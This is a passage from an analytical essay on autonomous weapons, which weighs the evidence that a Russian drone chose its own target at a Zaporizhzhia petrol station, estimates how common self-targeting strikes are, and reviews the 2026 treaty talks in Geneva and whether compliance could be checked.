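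The accounts differ on which drone the readable module came from. Meduza attributes it to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could describe several drones. The Insider reports that the Jetson modules were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators found unencrypted modules both from this attack and in intact test drones. It is quite possible that a module survived the explosion, but one from an intact drone would be much easier to read. The table shows that outsiders have less evidence than the Ukrainian specialists.

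| Finding | Drones it concerns | Ukrainian officials and specialists | New York Times reporters | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna | The exploded drone and others | Examined the wrecks | Saw the wrecks of two drones | No role |
| No radio signals | The group of about six | Monitored the flight | Relied on officials | No role |
| Jetson Orin board | Several, reportedly including the exploded one | Recovered the boards | Photographed one in each of the two wrecks | Identified the boards from photographs |
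| Terrain pictures | At least one; accounts differ on which | Read the memory | Relied on specialists | No role |
| Code naming target types | At least one; accounts differ on which | Read the code | Relied on specialists | No role |
| Software chose the object at the station | The exploded drone | Inferred it from the other findings | Relied on officials and specialists | No role |

The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, according to Meduza. Nvidia confirmed its product only in photographs of hardware from two other drones, and could not establish what software the boards had been running or whether the fatal drone carried one. The company said it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track them once resellers have them. Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided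 Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

If all the drones in the group had the same equipment, a finding from an intact one applies almost equally well to the one that exploded. That assumption is reasonable for a mass-produced drone but less safe for an experimental one, because engineers testing a new system often fly different versions side by side. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones around Zaporizhzhia since May.

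Beskrestnov found that the Molniya shot down earlier had a separate detonation circuit, which would destroy the drone if anyone opened its top cover. It seems strange to protect the drone this way and leave the memory unencrypted. Perhaps the builders relied on the circuit instead of encryption, or had not bothered to encrypt software they were changing every week. There is no sign that anyone altered the data. But people who can read unencrypted memory can usually also write to it, so an independent laboratory would want a copy made soon after recovery and a record of who had handled the module since.

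Meduza's list of the evidence does not include a flight log, which is the most useful missing item. The target list shows what the drone could attack, but a log might show whether it had detected a tank before it hit the wall. The drone may have been flying towards a stored point at the station and crashed before its recognition program found anything, in which case it had not yet selected a target.

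### How much each clue should change the estimate

This worked example uses invented numbers to show how much these findings could change an initially sceptical reader's view.

Suppose the drone was piloted, navigated by camera to a preset aim point, or was self-targeting. Last-mile guidance counts as piloted, because a pilot has to mark the target over some kind of link. A reader starts by giving these three accounts probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, in that order. For each clue, the reader estimates how likely investigators would be to find it under each account, multiplies that account's probability by the estimate, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

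After the first clue, the missing antenna, the three products are 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016, 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. They add up to 0.196, so self-targeting now has a probability of 0.045 / 0.196, or about 23 percent. The other two clues work the same way.

| | Piloted | Preset aim point | Self-targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of finding no antenna | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
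| *Probability after this clue* | 8% | 69% | 23% |
| Chance of finding a Jetson board | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| *Probability after this clue* | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Chance of finding the target code | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| *Probability after this clue* | 5% | 9% | 86% |

The missing antenna nearly rules out a pilot, because it is 45 times as likely under self-targeting as under piloting. But it is equally likely under self-targeting and a preset aim point, so the preset aim point remains three times as probable as self-targeting and is the leading explanation at this stage. A missing antenna alone is therefore not enough to show that a drone is self-targeting.

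Finding the Jetson board triples the odds of self-targeting relative to either rival explanation. The increase is no larger because some builders would use a Jetson just to help a pilot or to navigate, although a smaller computer is enough for navigation.

The code distinguishes self-targeting from a preset aim point. A drone that only has to reach a stored position has little use for a list of things to attack, so the list is 9.5 times as likely under self-targeting as under a preset aim point. It is only 1.9 times as likely under self-targeting as under piloting, because a piloted drone that already has a Jetson might well carry recognition software to highlight targets on the pilot's screen. The antenna and the code therefore count against different alternatives, and neither would be convincing without the other.

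The choice of a petrol station as the target is weak evidence for any of the three accounts. The Center for Information Resilience, a non-profit that investigates war crimes, recorded 66 Russian attacks on petrol stations in June 2026, up from 15 in May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). On 3 July a Geran, a much heavier drone that usually attacks fixed positions, hit a station in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometres from the front, and injured six people. UNN reported that another drone hit a station in Zaporizhzhia on 9 July, killing one person and wounding three. Petrol stations do not move and their locations are public, so stored coordinates are enough to attack one. If the choice of target favours any of the accounts, it is probably the preset aim point.

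The campaign makes the reported code more believable. A station's petrol tanks are underground and its pumps cost only about $20,000 to $30,000 to replace, but above-ground propane tanks are an obvious target for a small drone. Station owners had begun to remove them or encase them in concrete. A developer preparing software for these attacks would have had good reason to include propane tanks in the list.

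### When the assumptions change

The 86 percent result depends on the starting probabilities, which are hard to estimate. Russia was still using piloted Molniyas in September, when it was fitting them with new digital video links, according to 24 Kanal. Beskrestnov told Radio NV that Ukraine shot down 30,000 Molniyas a month. Even if a thousand a month selected their own targets, that would be only about 3 percent of that number. But Euromaidan Press reports that Russia sent no more than ten Molniyas a day towards Zaporizhzhia, where it was testing the new variant. If two of those ten were self-targeting, the right starting probability for this attack would be 20 percent.

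The calculation also assumes that each clue adds new information, which may be wrong for the board and the code. If Russian engineers load the same software onto every Jetson, whatever the mission, investigators who find the board should expect to find the target list too, even in a drone with a preset aim point. The list would then add no information, and the probability of self-targeting would stay at 47 percent.

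Specialists could also have misread the code. The entry for propane tanks might have come from a general training set or marked landmarks for navigation. If there is a one in five chance that the code is worthless as evidence, the weighted average of the results with and without it is 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 47, or about 78 percent.

| Change to the example | Self-targeting after all three clues |
|---|---|
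| No change | 86% |
| Self-targeting starts at 1 percent, piloted at 84 | 54% |
| Self-targeting starts at 20 percent, piloted at 65 | 96% |
| One piloted drone in ten has no antenna, for example because it uses a cable | 71% |
| Half of the Jetson drones with a preset aim point also carry the target code | 63% |
| Every Jetson drone carries the target code | 47% |
| One chance in five that specialists misread the code | 78% |

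The cable is the easiest of these problems to dismiss, because specialists would probably have noticed a spool of fibre in an intact wreck. Shared software is the most serious problem. If specialists have Jetson modules from drones that only navigated, they can easily check whether those modules contain the same list.

All three clues also reached the public mainly through the same Ukrainian officials and specialists. The photographs and Nvidia's reply give some independent support for the claims about the board, but the claims about the code have no similar support, and the code is the most important evidence for whether the weapon chose its own target or flew to a preset aim point. Letting outside specialists examine the code would probably help settle that question more than further photographs of circuit boards.

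It seems more likely than not that this variant of the Molniya could select an object by itself, and that Russia was using it that way around Zaporizhzhia. It is less certain that the drone that killed three people selected anything before it hit the wall.

### Is a tank inside a chosen station a target?

Even if the specialists read the code correctly, there are two ways to describe what the drone did. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it, and the software only chose where to hit it. Pilots make a similar choice when they steer a guided drone towards the weaker part of a battle tank. If the target was a propane tank, the station was a small search area, and the software selected the target.

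The official definitions do not clearly agree on whether the drone is autonomous. Under the ICRC's definition it looks autonomous, because it strikes when its camera picture matches a general profile, "propane tank", and its users do not know exactly which tank it will hit. One could object that someone had already defined the target by naming the station. That objection is stronger under the American directive, because the tanks at one station are arguably a specific target group that an operator has selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If planners had told the same drone to attack propane tanks anywhere in the city, it would be autonomous under both definitions.

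A more practical test is what the drone would do at a station whose owner had removed the tanks. If it flew into a stored point on the forecourt anyway, the software would only be improving its aim. If it attacked something else on its list, perhaps a car in the queue, or left to look for tanks elsewhere, it would clearly be selecting targets. The rules for what the drone does when it finds no match could show which of these would happen, but the list of object types alone cannot. Public accounts name only propane tanks, and it would be useful to know whether the list also included vehicles or people.

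Two drones can both be "self-targeting" and still leave very different amounts to their software, partly because of the size of the area they search. A drone that searches within 50 metres of a chosen point covers less than one hectare. With a radius of 5 kilometres, it would cover 10,000 times as much ground and come across far more harmless objects that resemble its targets.

The worked example leaves out another possibility. A planner could have picked one particular propane tank from a photograph of the station, so that the drone only had to find it again, as in one reading of X-Drone's long-range software. The wreck would then contain no antenna, a capable processor and code for recognising propane tanks, as reported. The three clues cannot distinguish this from self-targeting, so the two explanations would have to share the 86 percent. Mission settings might distinguish them by showing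 whether the planner marked one tank or just the station.

People reportedly chose the station, and software chose the object to hit. This meets the usual meaning of self-targeting, in which a weapon selects its target within limits that people have set, but it is a narrow case, and many later summaries left out the limits. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts considered the deaths the first that Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) stated that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station", but people had selected the station, and the drone hit a wall before it reached its intended target.

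As far as anyone knows, the software did not choose the three victims. They died because the drone failed to get past a building, and a drone with a preset aim point could have hit the same wall. The drone's independence may still have mattered, because without a radio link nobody could call off the attack when people were sheltering nearby. According to the investigators, people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, whereas analysts cited by Semafor were concerned that such weapons leave machines to determine what is a legitimate target.

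## How common self-targeting is, and what forecasts assume

If the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike did choose its own target, then *m*, the share of attacks in which the weapon makes that choice, is above zero. But that is only one attack, so *m* could still be one in a hundred or one in a million. Estimating *m* requires a count of self-targeting attacks and a count of all attacks over the same period. Ukraine publishes a good deal about its drone attacks as a whole, but no country appears to have published a figure for self-targeting ones.

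### The figures that exist

Ukrainian drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and the armed forces record each strike, according to the President of Ukraine. Glavnoe's *Ukrainian drones have struck more than 800,000 Russian targets* (2026) reports that by late June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, had announced more than 800,000 verified targets for that year. That is a pace of roughly 1.6 million a year.

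The defence ministry evidently keeps details of each strike. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) gives part of the ministry's breakdown for 2025: nearly 240,000 strikes on people, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on other drones. It is unclear whether the records also show who or what selected the target. Officials publish drones' share of all strikes, which Fedorov put at 95 percent in September (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure compares drones with artillery and other weapons, so it can rise without any change in autonomy.

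Launches are harder to count than hits, so deliveries are used as a proxy for them. Ukraine's armed forces expected to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to ArmyInform's *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts the country's 2025 output of all drone types at 4 million or more.

For guidance equipment, the most specific numbers concern two American companies. In July 2025 Auterion announced an order for 33,000 guidance kits, having previously shipped "thousands" (Defence Industry Europe, *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*). A year later it had supplied about 40,000 and was starting on another 50,000 (Breaking Defense, *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs*, 2026). The other company, Perennial Autonomy, makes the Bumblebee drone. A source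 close to the company told Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, that Ukraine had been sent tens of thousands of them (Rozouvan, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, 2026). Perennial also makes the Hornet, a loitering munition with a longer range. A defence source said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting" (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026).

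| Share | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones with Auterion kits, 2025 | 33,000 kits ordered | 3 million FPV drones delivered | About 1% |
| Drones with guidance from either American company, 2025 and 2026 | At least 120,000 delivered or on order | 11 million drones made or planned | About 1% |
| Hornet strikes with AI guidance, summer 2026 | "Majority", from one source | All Hornet strikes; number not given | Over 50% |
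| All Ukrainian drone strikes with last-mile guidance | No public figure | About 1.6 million a year | Unknown |
| All Ukrainian drone strikes with self-targeting | No public figure | About 1.6 million a year | Unknown |

The 1 percent in the second row is a minimum because it leaves out every Ukrainian supplier. One of them, the Fourth Law, has fitted its modules to drones from dozens of manufacturers, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes AI as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly for last-mile targeting, which would mean the true share is far above 1 percent. The published deliveries can't show whether that share is 5 percent or 50 percent.

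Product counts don't help much in estimating how common self-targeting is because, like SIPRI's inventory, they give a module on one drone the same weight as a module on fifty thousand. *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (The Strategist, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems at the front by August 2026. A defence ministry statement carried by For UA (2026) lists 46 such products on the state's online market for military units.

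Even with perfect records, how common self-targeting appears would depend on whether we count launches or hits. If one drone in ten has guidance, 1,000 launches include 100 guided drones and 900 others. If guided drones hit 75 percent of the time and the rest hit 15 percent of the time, which is roughly what interviewees told CSIS, the guided drones score 75 hits and the others score 135. Guided drones then make up 10 percent of launches but 36 percent of hits.

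Ukraine's official position, as summarised by Small Wars Journal, is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Fedorov's later account of tests in Crimea contradicts this, unless testing does not count as fielding.

### Who chooses the Hornet's targets

The Hornet matters more to the estimate than any other Ukrainian weapon because Ukraine uses so many and observers disagree about whether a person or the drone selects the targets. It is a propeller-driven aircraft that has a wingspan of about 2 metres and costs roughly $6,000. Crews launch it from a catapult to hunt trucks on supply roads far behind the Russian front. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the sustained attacks on convoys by drones of this class to spring 2026.

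George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War gave the strongest account of self-targeting in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 investigation republished by Modern Ghana. He said that once the Hornet drone enters Russian-held territory, its software lets it "independently select its target", even without a connection to the pilot. But he also said the AI's precise role was unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

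*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) draws on Russian examinations of wreckage and on media reports, and concludes instead that software identifies objects and puts prompts on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which object to attack. The source close to Perennial told Janes much the same about the Bumblebee, and added that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. If that policy is real, it should cover the Hornet too.

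In July 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said the Americans had left the Hornet drone's choice of target entirely to program code, so it might hit a bus full of children (Feshchuk, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* ["Expert explains how American Hornet drones are guided"]). By October he was calling the Hornet's "smart AI" a myth and attributing its behaviour to preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* ["Myth of 'smart AI' in Ukraine's Hornet drone dispelled"]). The statements can both be true, since a preset rule to dive at the most truck-like object is enough for self-targeting. Both also suited Russian state media, since he first blamed a machine for endangering civilians and then belittled an effective weapon.

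The hardware fits either account. Hornets can carry radios on unusual frequencies, a Starlink terminal or a mesh modem, so an operator can often watch the video from more than 100 kilometres away. The cameras pick up a target at 300 to 500 metres. At the speeds Shumlianskyi reports, the drone covers that distance in about 5 to 18 seconds, which gives an operator enough time to approve a target marked on the screen but not to examine it closely.

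Combat videos typically show a red square closing around a truck. But the crew receives footage from the drone's own camera only while the link works, so the attacks where Barros's account matters most are the least likely to produce a video.

The evidence seems to favor the account in which operators choose the targets in normal use. Barros may have been describing a fallback mode, and no published source shows how often crews rely on one. Who chooses makes a large difference to Ukraine's *m*. Ukraine hits about 400,000 targets in three months. If software chose the target in every AI-guided Hornet strike, and each of those drones hit something, Hornets alone would put *m* at between about 1.2 and 2.5 percent, whereas they would add nothing to it if operators chose.

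### What soldiers and developers report

Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, manufacturers, officers and analysts in April 2026, and none described routine self-targeting. "Jack", who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, thought that systems able to search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that Russian operators still chose the target, while their drones were getting better at pursuing it. In May, New York Times reporter Kramer (2026) judged in *Enter the killer robots* that AI in Ukrainian weapons was "still in its infancy" and most useful for helping pilots spot things like a camouflaged tank.

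By October the language was bolder. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), for Radio Svoboda, wrote under a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. No operator any more". But the quotation introducing their article praises software that detects a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it, and puts a square on it. That is target recognition, not target selection. LB.ua (2026) recalled that in March soldiers of the Khartia brigade had said the Bumblebee could work with or without a pilot. A month after the soldiers spoke, the source close to its maker called it "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous". These accounts are consistent if the soldiers meant that the drone can work without a pilot once the pilot has picked the target, which is how Lipa's crew used theirs near Borysivka.

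The change in tone between April and October is fairly good evidence that ordinary crews became familiar with recognition software, but weak evidence that self-targeting spread, because the people and products were different.

### Gaza, Iran and a Swedish test range

The argument about AI in Gaza has mostly concerned software that proposes targets to officers. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military replied that its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check each target themselves. Even by the officers' account, a person approved the target before an aircraft dropped the bomb. The strikes therefore don't belong in *m*, although they raise serious questions about how meaningful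 that approval was.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the weapons most likely to have selected their own targets are automatic air defences, since crews facing many missiles and drones at once have little time to approve each shot. Shahed-type attack drones are less likely to have done so, because they usually fly to stored coordinates. To count the engagements in which air defences selected their own targets, an outsider would need to know the operating mode of each ship or battery when it fired. SIPRI could not establish how navies normally used these modes even in peacetime, and navies have more reason for secrecy during a war.

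Defensive shots could easily make up most of a worldwide estimate. A single night of missile attacks might involve more automatic engagements than all the reported cases of self-targeting drones in Ukraine, so anyone who quotes a global rate needs to say whether it includes defensive shots.

One of the clearest accounts from outside Ukraine describes a test in Sweden in January 2026. According to InternetUA, a small drone flew over a test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by with a working link but did not intervene. The operating mode is known because the software company, Scaleout, wanted to publicise it. The test does not count towards *m*, which covers only attacks in war, but it shows that suitable hardware and software exist well beyond the two armies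 in Ukraine.

### Which attacks become visible

Ukraine's strike totals come from a system that gives units "e-Points" for every confirmed strike, which they exchange for drones and other equipment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drones hit over 800,000 Russian military targets* (2026). Crews therefore have a strong reason to document hits but none to document misses. The system probably also hides self-targeting, because a drone that attacks after losing its link sends back no proof, and its crew earns nothing unless another drone films the result.

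Manufacturers make stronger claims for AI guidance. The Fourth Law, which was raising investment at the time, said that its last-mile guidance makes missions two to four times as successful for about 10 percent more money. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected much of the talk of AI in Ukrainian drones was driven by marketing. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, has called for standard benchmarks, which would let buyers compare such claims.

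Armies also have reasons to hide their failures. A commander whose drone picked out a friendly soldier or a civilian car has little to gain from publishing the log, and each side in Ukraine publicises the other's worst cases. Overall, the public record probably exaggerates how well last-mile guidance works. Estimates of how often weapons select their own targets could be too high or too low, because advertising inflates them while official denials and missing video reduce them.

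The war in Ukraine also receives far more scrutiny than other wars, so the locations of known cases partly reflect where people have looked. If outsiders detected one self-targeting attack in ten in Ukraine and one in a thousand elsewhere, equal numbers of attacks would produce a hundred times as many reports from Ukraine.

### "Years, not decades"

In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The letter predicted that deploying them would be feasible "within years, not decades". It counted armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria as autonomous weapons, but not cruise missiles or piloted drones.

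Whether that forecast came true, and when, depends on what counts as the first autonomous attack and how much proof a reader requires.

| What counts | Evidence accepted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon in service can detect an object and fire at it without a command | Published descriptions of ship guns | 1980s |
| A drone with recognition software reportedly hunts down troops | Two sentences in a UN report | 2020 |
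| Drones without a link reportedly find and kill soldiers | One interested witness | 2024, possibly 2023 |
| A drone of a type used in a known fatal attack carries a list of things to attack | Wrecks and code, read mainly by one side | July 2026 |
| A log shows the weapon selecting its target in combat | A published log | No known case |

The 1980s entry marks when such guns were in service, not a particular shot, and counting mines would make it much earlier. Some headlines now treat the 2026 entry as settled, including *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

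The letter's forecast was probably right for its own example of a quadcopter, since even the 2024 test came only nine years later. But the forecast was about feasibility, which is much easier to reach than common use. The signatories also expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", meaning cheap and widespread. Attack drones are now both, but nobody has shown that self-targeting ones are.

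Newer forecasts are hardly more precise. In April 2026 Walrus expected "increasing adoption within the next 18 months", which runs to October 2027. Any growth would satisfy this, even from one attack a month to two. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considered a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. In 2025 Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day, so Russia may have passed that mark that year if every V2U selects its own targets. In October 2026, after President Zelensky warned about AI, RBC-Ukraine asked in a headline whether war without people was a year away.

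Sceptical forecasts have the same weakness. The Kyiv Independent described full autonomy as out of reach and likely to stay that way, while Azhnyuk told the paper that one-off demonstrations were already feasible and only mass deployment was nowhere in sight. These two judgements conflict only if "full autonomy" means the same thing in both.

### If the share doubled every six months

A simple projection shows how much depends on the starting point. If the share of self-targeting strikes is *m*₀ today and doubles every *d* years, it reaches half of all strikes after

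*T* = *d* × log₂(0.5 / *m*₀).

If the share starts at 0.1 percent, it has to double about nine times to reach 50 percent. At six months per doubling, that takes about 4.5 years, or until mid-2031 for a forecast made in December 2026. If the share starts at 5 percent, it reaches 50 percent in about 1.7 years, in the summer of 2028. These dates are illustrations, since nobody has measured either the starting share or the doubling time.

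| Starting share | Self-targeting strikes a year, out of 1.6 million | Years to half, doubling every 6 months | Years to half, doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 160 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 16,000 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 80,000 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Some starting shares are easier to judge as numbers of strikes. At the summer 2026 rate, Ukraine uses about 40,000 Hornets a year. A starting share of 5 percent would require twice that many self-targeting strikes, so another widely used weapon would have to have gone unnoticed. At the low end, ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and an unknown number of strikes in Crimea aren't enough to establish even 160 self-targeting strikes a year. For Ukraine, any share from almost zero to about 2 percent fits the public evidence. Russia's share is even harder to bound because there is no comparable total for its drone strikes.

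Steady doubling of the self-targeting share is also a strong assumption. Ukraine's total strikes roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. If that continued while the share doubled twice a year, the number of self-targeting strikes would have to grow eightfold every year. The share's growth must also slow as the share approaches 100 percent. A common way to model this is to double the odds instead of the share, which lengthens the two main examples to about 5.0 and 2.1 years.

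Poor accuracy could stop the growth much earlier. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, despite plenty of training footage of Russian tanks. Ukraine's video analysis software detects about 70 percent of enemy hardware, according to the head of the defence ministry's AI centre. Opponents also adapt. Stepanenko said that after a Ukrainian drone raid, Russia put tyres and different paint on its aircraft so that they would no longer match stored images.

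How common self-targeting can become also depends on the kinds of target. Fedorov's aides told Kramer that recognition software concentrated on equipment, not soldiers. Light and heavy vehicles made up only about 11 percent of the targets Ukraine hit in 2025. Even if software chose all of those, self-targeting would account for far less than half of the total unless armies also let software choose people, positions and other objects.

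Cost is less of an obstacle to simple guidance than to reliable target selection. The Fourth Law's cheapest module sells for $150, while Auterion receives $2,000 per drone under its 2026 contract. Good thermal cameras are expensive, and Jack stressed that software cannot reliably detect a target that fills only a few pixels. Last-mile guidance already defeats most jamming near the target, so a buyer would pay extra for target selection mainly to attack where no link works at all, or to let one operator direct several attacks at once. Walrus considered needing fewer operators a significant advantage for an army short of soldiers.

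Fibre-optic drones compete with self-targeting software for funding. In *20% to 70%*, Vivdych (2026) reports that drones controlled by cable made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. A pilot with a clear picture and an unjammable link has little need for software that picks targets. If none of the cable drones selects its own targets, self-targeting drones cannot exceed 30 percent of those the National Guard uses until the share of cable drones falls.

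A policy change could make *m* jump suddenly rather than rise smoothly. Auterion (2026) plans to give its 50,000 drones the ability to attack as a swarm through a software update, with no new hardware. A later update might also add self-targeting, which is different from swarming. The share of drones with suitable software could then rise within weeks, and *m* could follow as soon as an order changed. Fedorov favoured moving quickly towards autonomous weapons and met resistance from within the military, so his dismissal in July may have delayed such an order. A trend line fitted to past attacks would miss the effect of a policy decision, whether it raised or lowered *m*.

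### A question that could have an answer

A forecast can be scored only if people agree beforehand on what would make it true. For self-targeting, they must agree on the definition, the armed force, the period, the denominator and the evidence. One possible question is "In 2028, will software select the target in at least 5 percent of Ukrainian drone launches against ground targets, with no person having designated that object before or after launch?" This wording excludes last-mile guidance and air defence. It counts launches rather than hits, so a higher hit rate doesn't inflate the share of guided drones. It would also need a rule for cases like the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, where people chose the site and software reportedly chose the object.

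It is hard to find someone who can settle a forecasting question about how common self-targeting is, because only the armed forces hold the mission logs. An answer that relied on their word would reflect what they are willing to admit. An auditor could instead read the logs from a random sample of launches and count the missing logs separately. If the true share of self-targeting launches were 5 percent, an estimate from 2,000 usable logs would usually be within about one percentage point of it, but no army has offered this kind of access.

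Forecasters who want an answer without it can ask about public events, such as whether Ukraine will, by 2028, publish a rule that permits drones to select human targets, or whether specialists from a country outside the war will publish the attack rules recovered from at least three types of captured drone. Ukraine's rule would remove one reason to expect *m* to stay low, and the recovered attack rules would show which weapons could raise it, though neither would reveal *m* itself.

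## Treaty talks and whether compliance could be checked, 2013 to November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years writing international rules on autonomous weapons. They had no count of the attacks such weapons carry out. Checking compliance with a limit would be as hard as scoring a forecast about the weapons' use, because both require evidence about who or what selected each target, and armies hold most of it.

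### What governments agreed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states whose protocols limit weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings followed between 2014 and 2016, and a formal group of government experts then took over. The group's latest mandate is to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so it could draft the contents of a rule before members agreed whether the rule would be binding.

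The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week later. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, the agreed elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. The chair did not mention inspections in his summary. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

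Before the November conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that about 100 states support legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Løvold (2026), writing as a campaigner in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts that by 3:30 a.m. on the last night, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Members are now to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They have not decided whether it would be legally binding, and any one of them can block it because they decide by consensus.

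The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia told the September meeting that existing law covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods of control. That would make compliance almost impossible to check, since inspectors would have no common standard for judging a state's conduct.

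### Reading the definition as an inspector

The latest definition is in paragraph 25 of the September report. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, gives the exact wording. To apply the definition, an inspector would have to turn each part of it into a question of fact.

| Words of paragraph 25 | What an inspector would have to establish | Where the answer might be |
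|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Which drones, sensors and computers belong to the system | Network records, wreckage |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Whether software can pick out an object and attack it | Attack rules, list of object classes |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Whether the attack can kill | Warhead |
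| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Whether the system can do all this when nobody acts after activation | Operating modes, mission logs |

Only the warhead is easy to check.

Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair put on record the interpretation that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them and that a weapon's purpose or primary function does not matter, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it. The definition therefore depends on what a weapon can do, not on how often crews let it do so.

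A captured drone with a working self-targeting mode would meet the definition even if its crew had always steered it by hand, so an inspector would not need to reconstruct its last flight. The definition is also broader than many people might expect, and would probably cover a Phalanx gun, since the gun can fire by itself at an aircraft with people on board.

But "capable" could refer to the software installed today or to any software the drone could run. If only installed software counts, an army can stockpile piloted drones and keep the self-targeting update on a server. Counting possible updates would make almost any drone with a camera, a fast enough processor and a connection to the flight controls an autonomous weapon, so the category would no longer distinguish autonomous drones from piloted ones.

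The chair also addressed the kind of case that divides the ICRC and the Pentagon, a munition fired at a column of tanks. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target and the weapon works out which objects to attack, the weapon stays within the definition. This implies that choosing a particular formation can take a weapon outside the definition, much as it can under the American directive. That is hard to reconcile with a test of capability, because the same munition could also attack any tanks it found in a valley. If the exception covers only the one shot, an inspector would need to see the crew's orders as well as the munition.

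The wording kept changing until the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the chair's suggestions on paragraph 25, dated 31 August, and another draft of the report, dated 3 September. In an August working paper, the ICRC had called the July version "workable and principled" and asked governments not to weaken it. In one change since the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the components no longer have to be "functionally integrated" and only have to operate together.

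The chair said the meaning was the same, but EJIL: Talk! questions this. Designers deliberately integrate a launcher with its missile, whereas a network can connect its parts much more loosely. One sensor may detect a truck, another may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack it. The parts of the "weapon system" could differ from one attack to the next, so an inspector could not identify them all by examining a drone in a warehouse.

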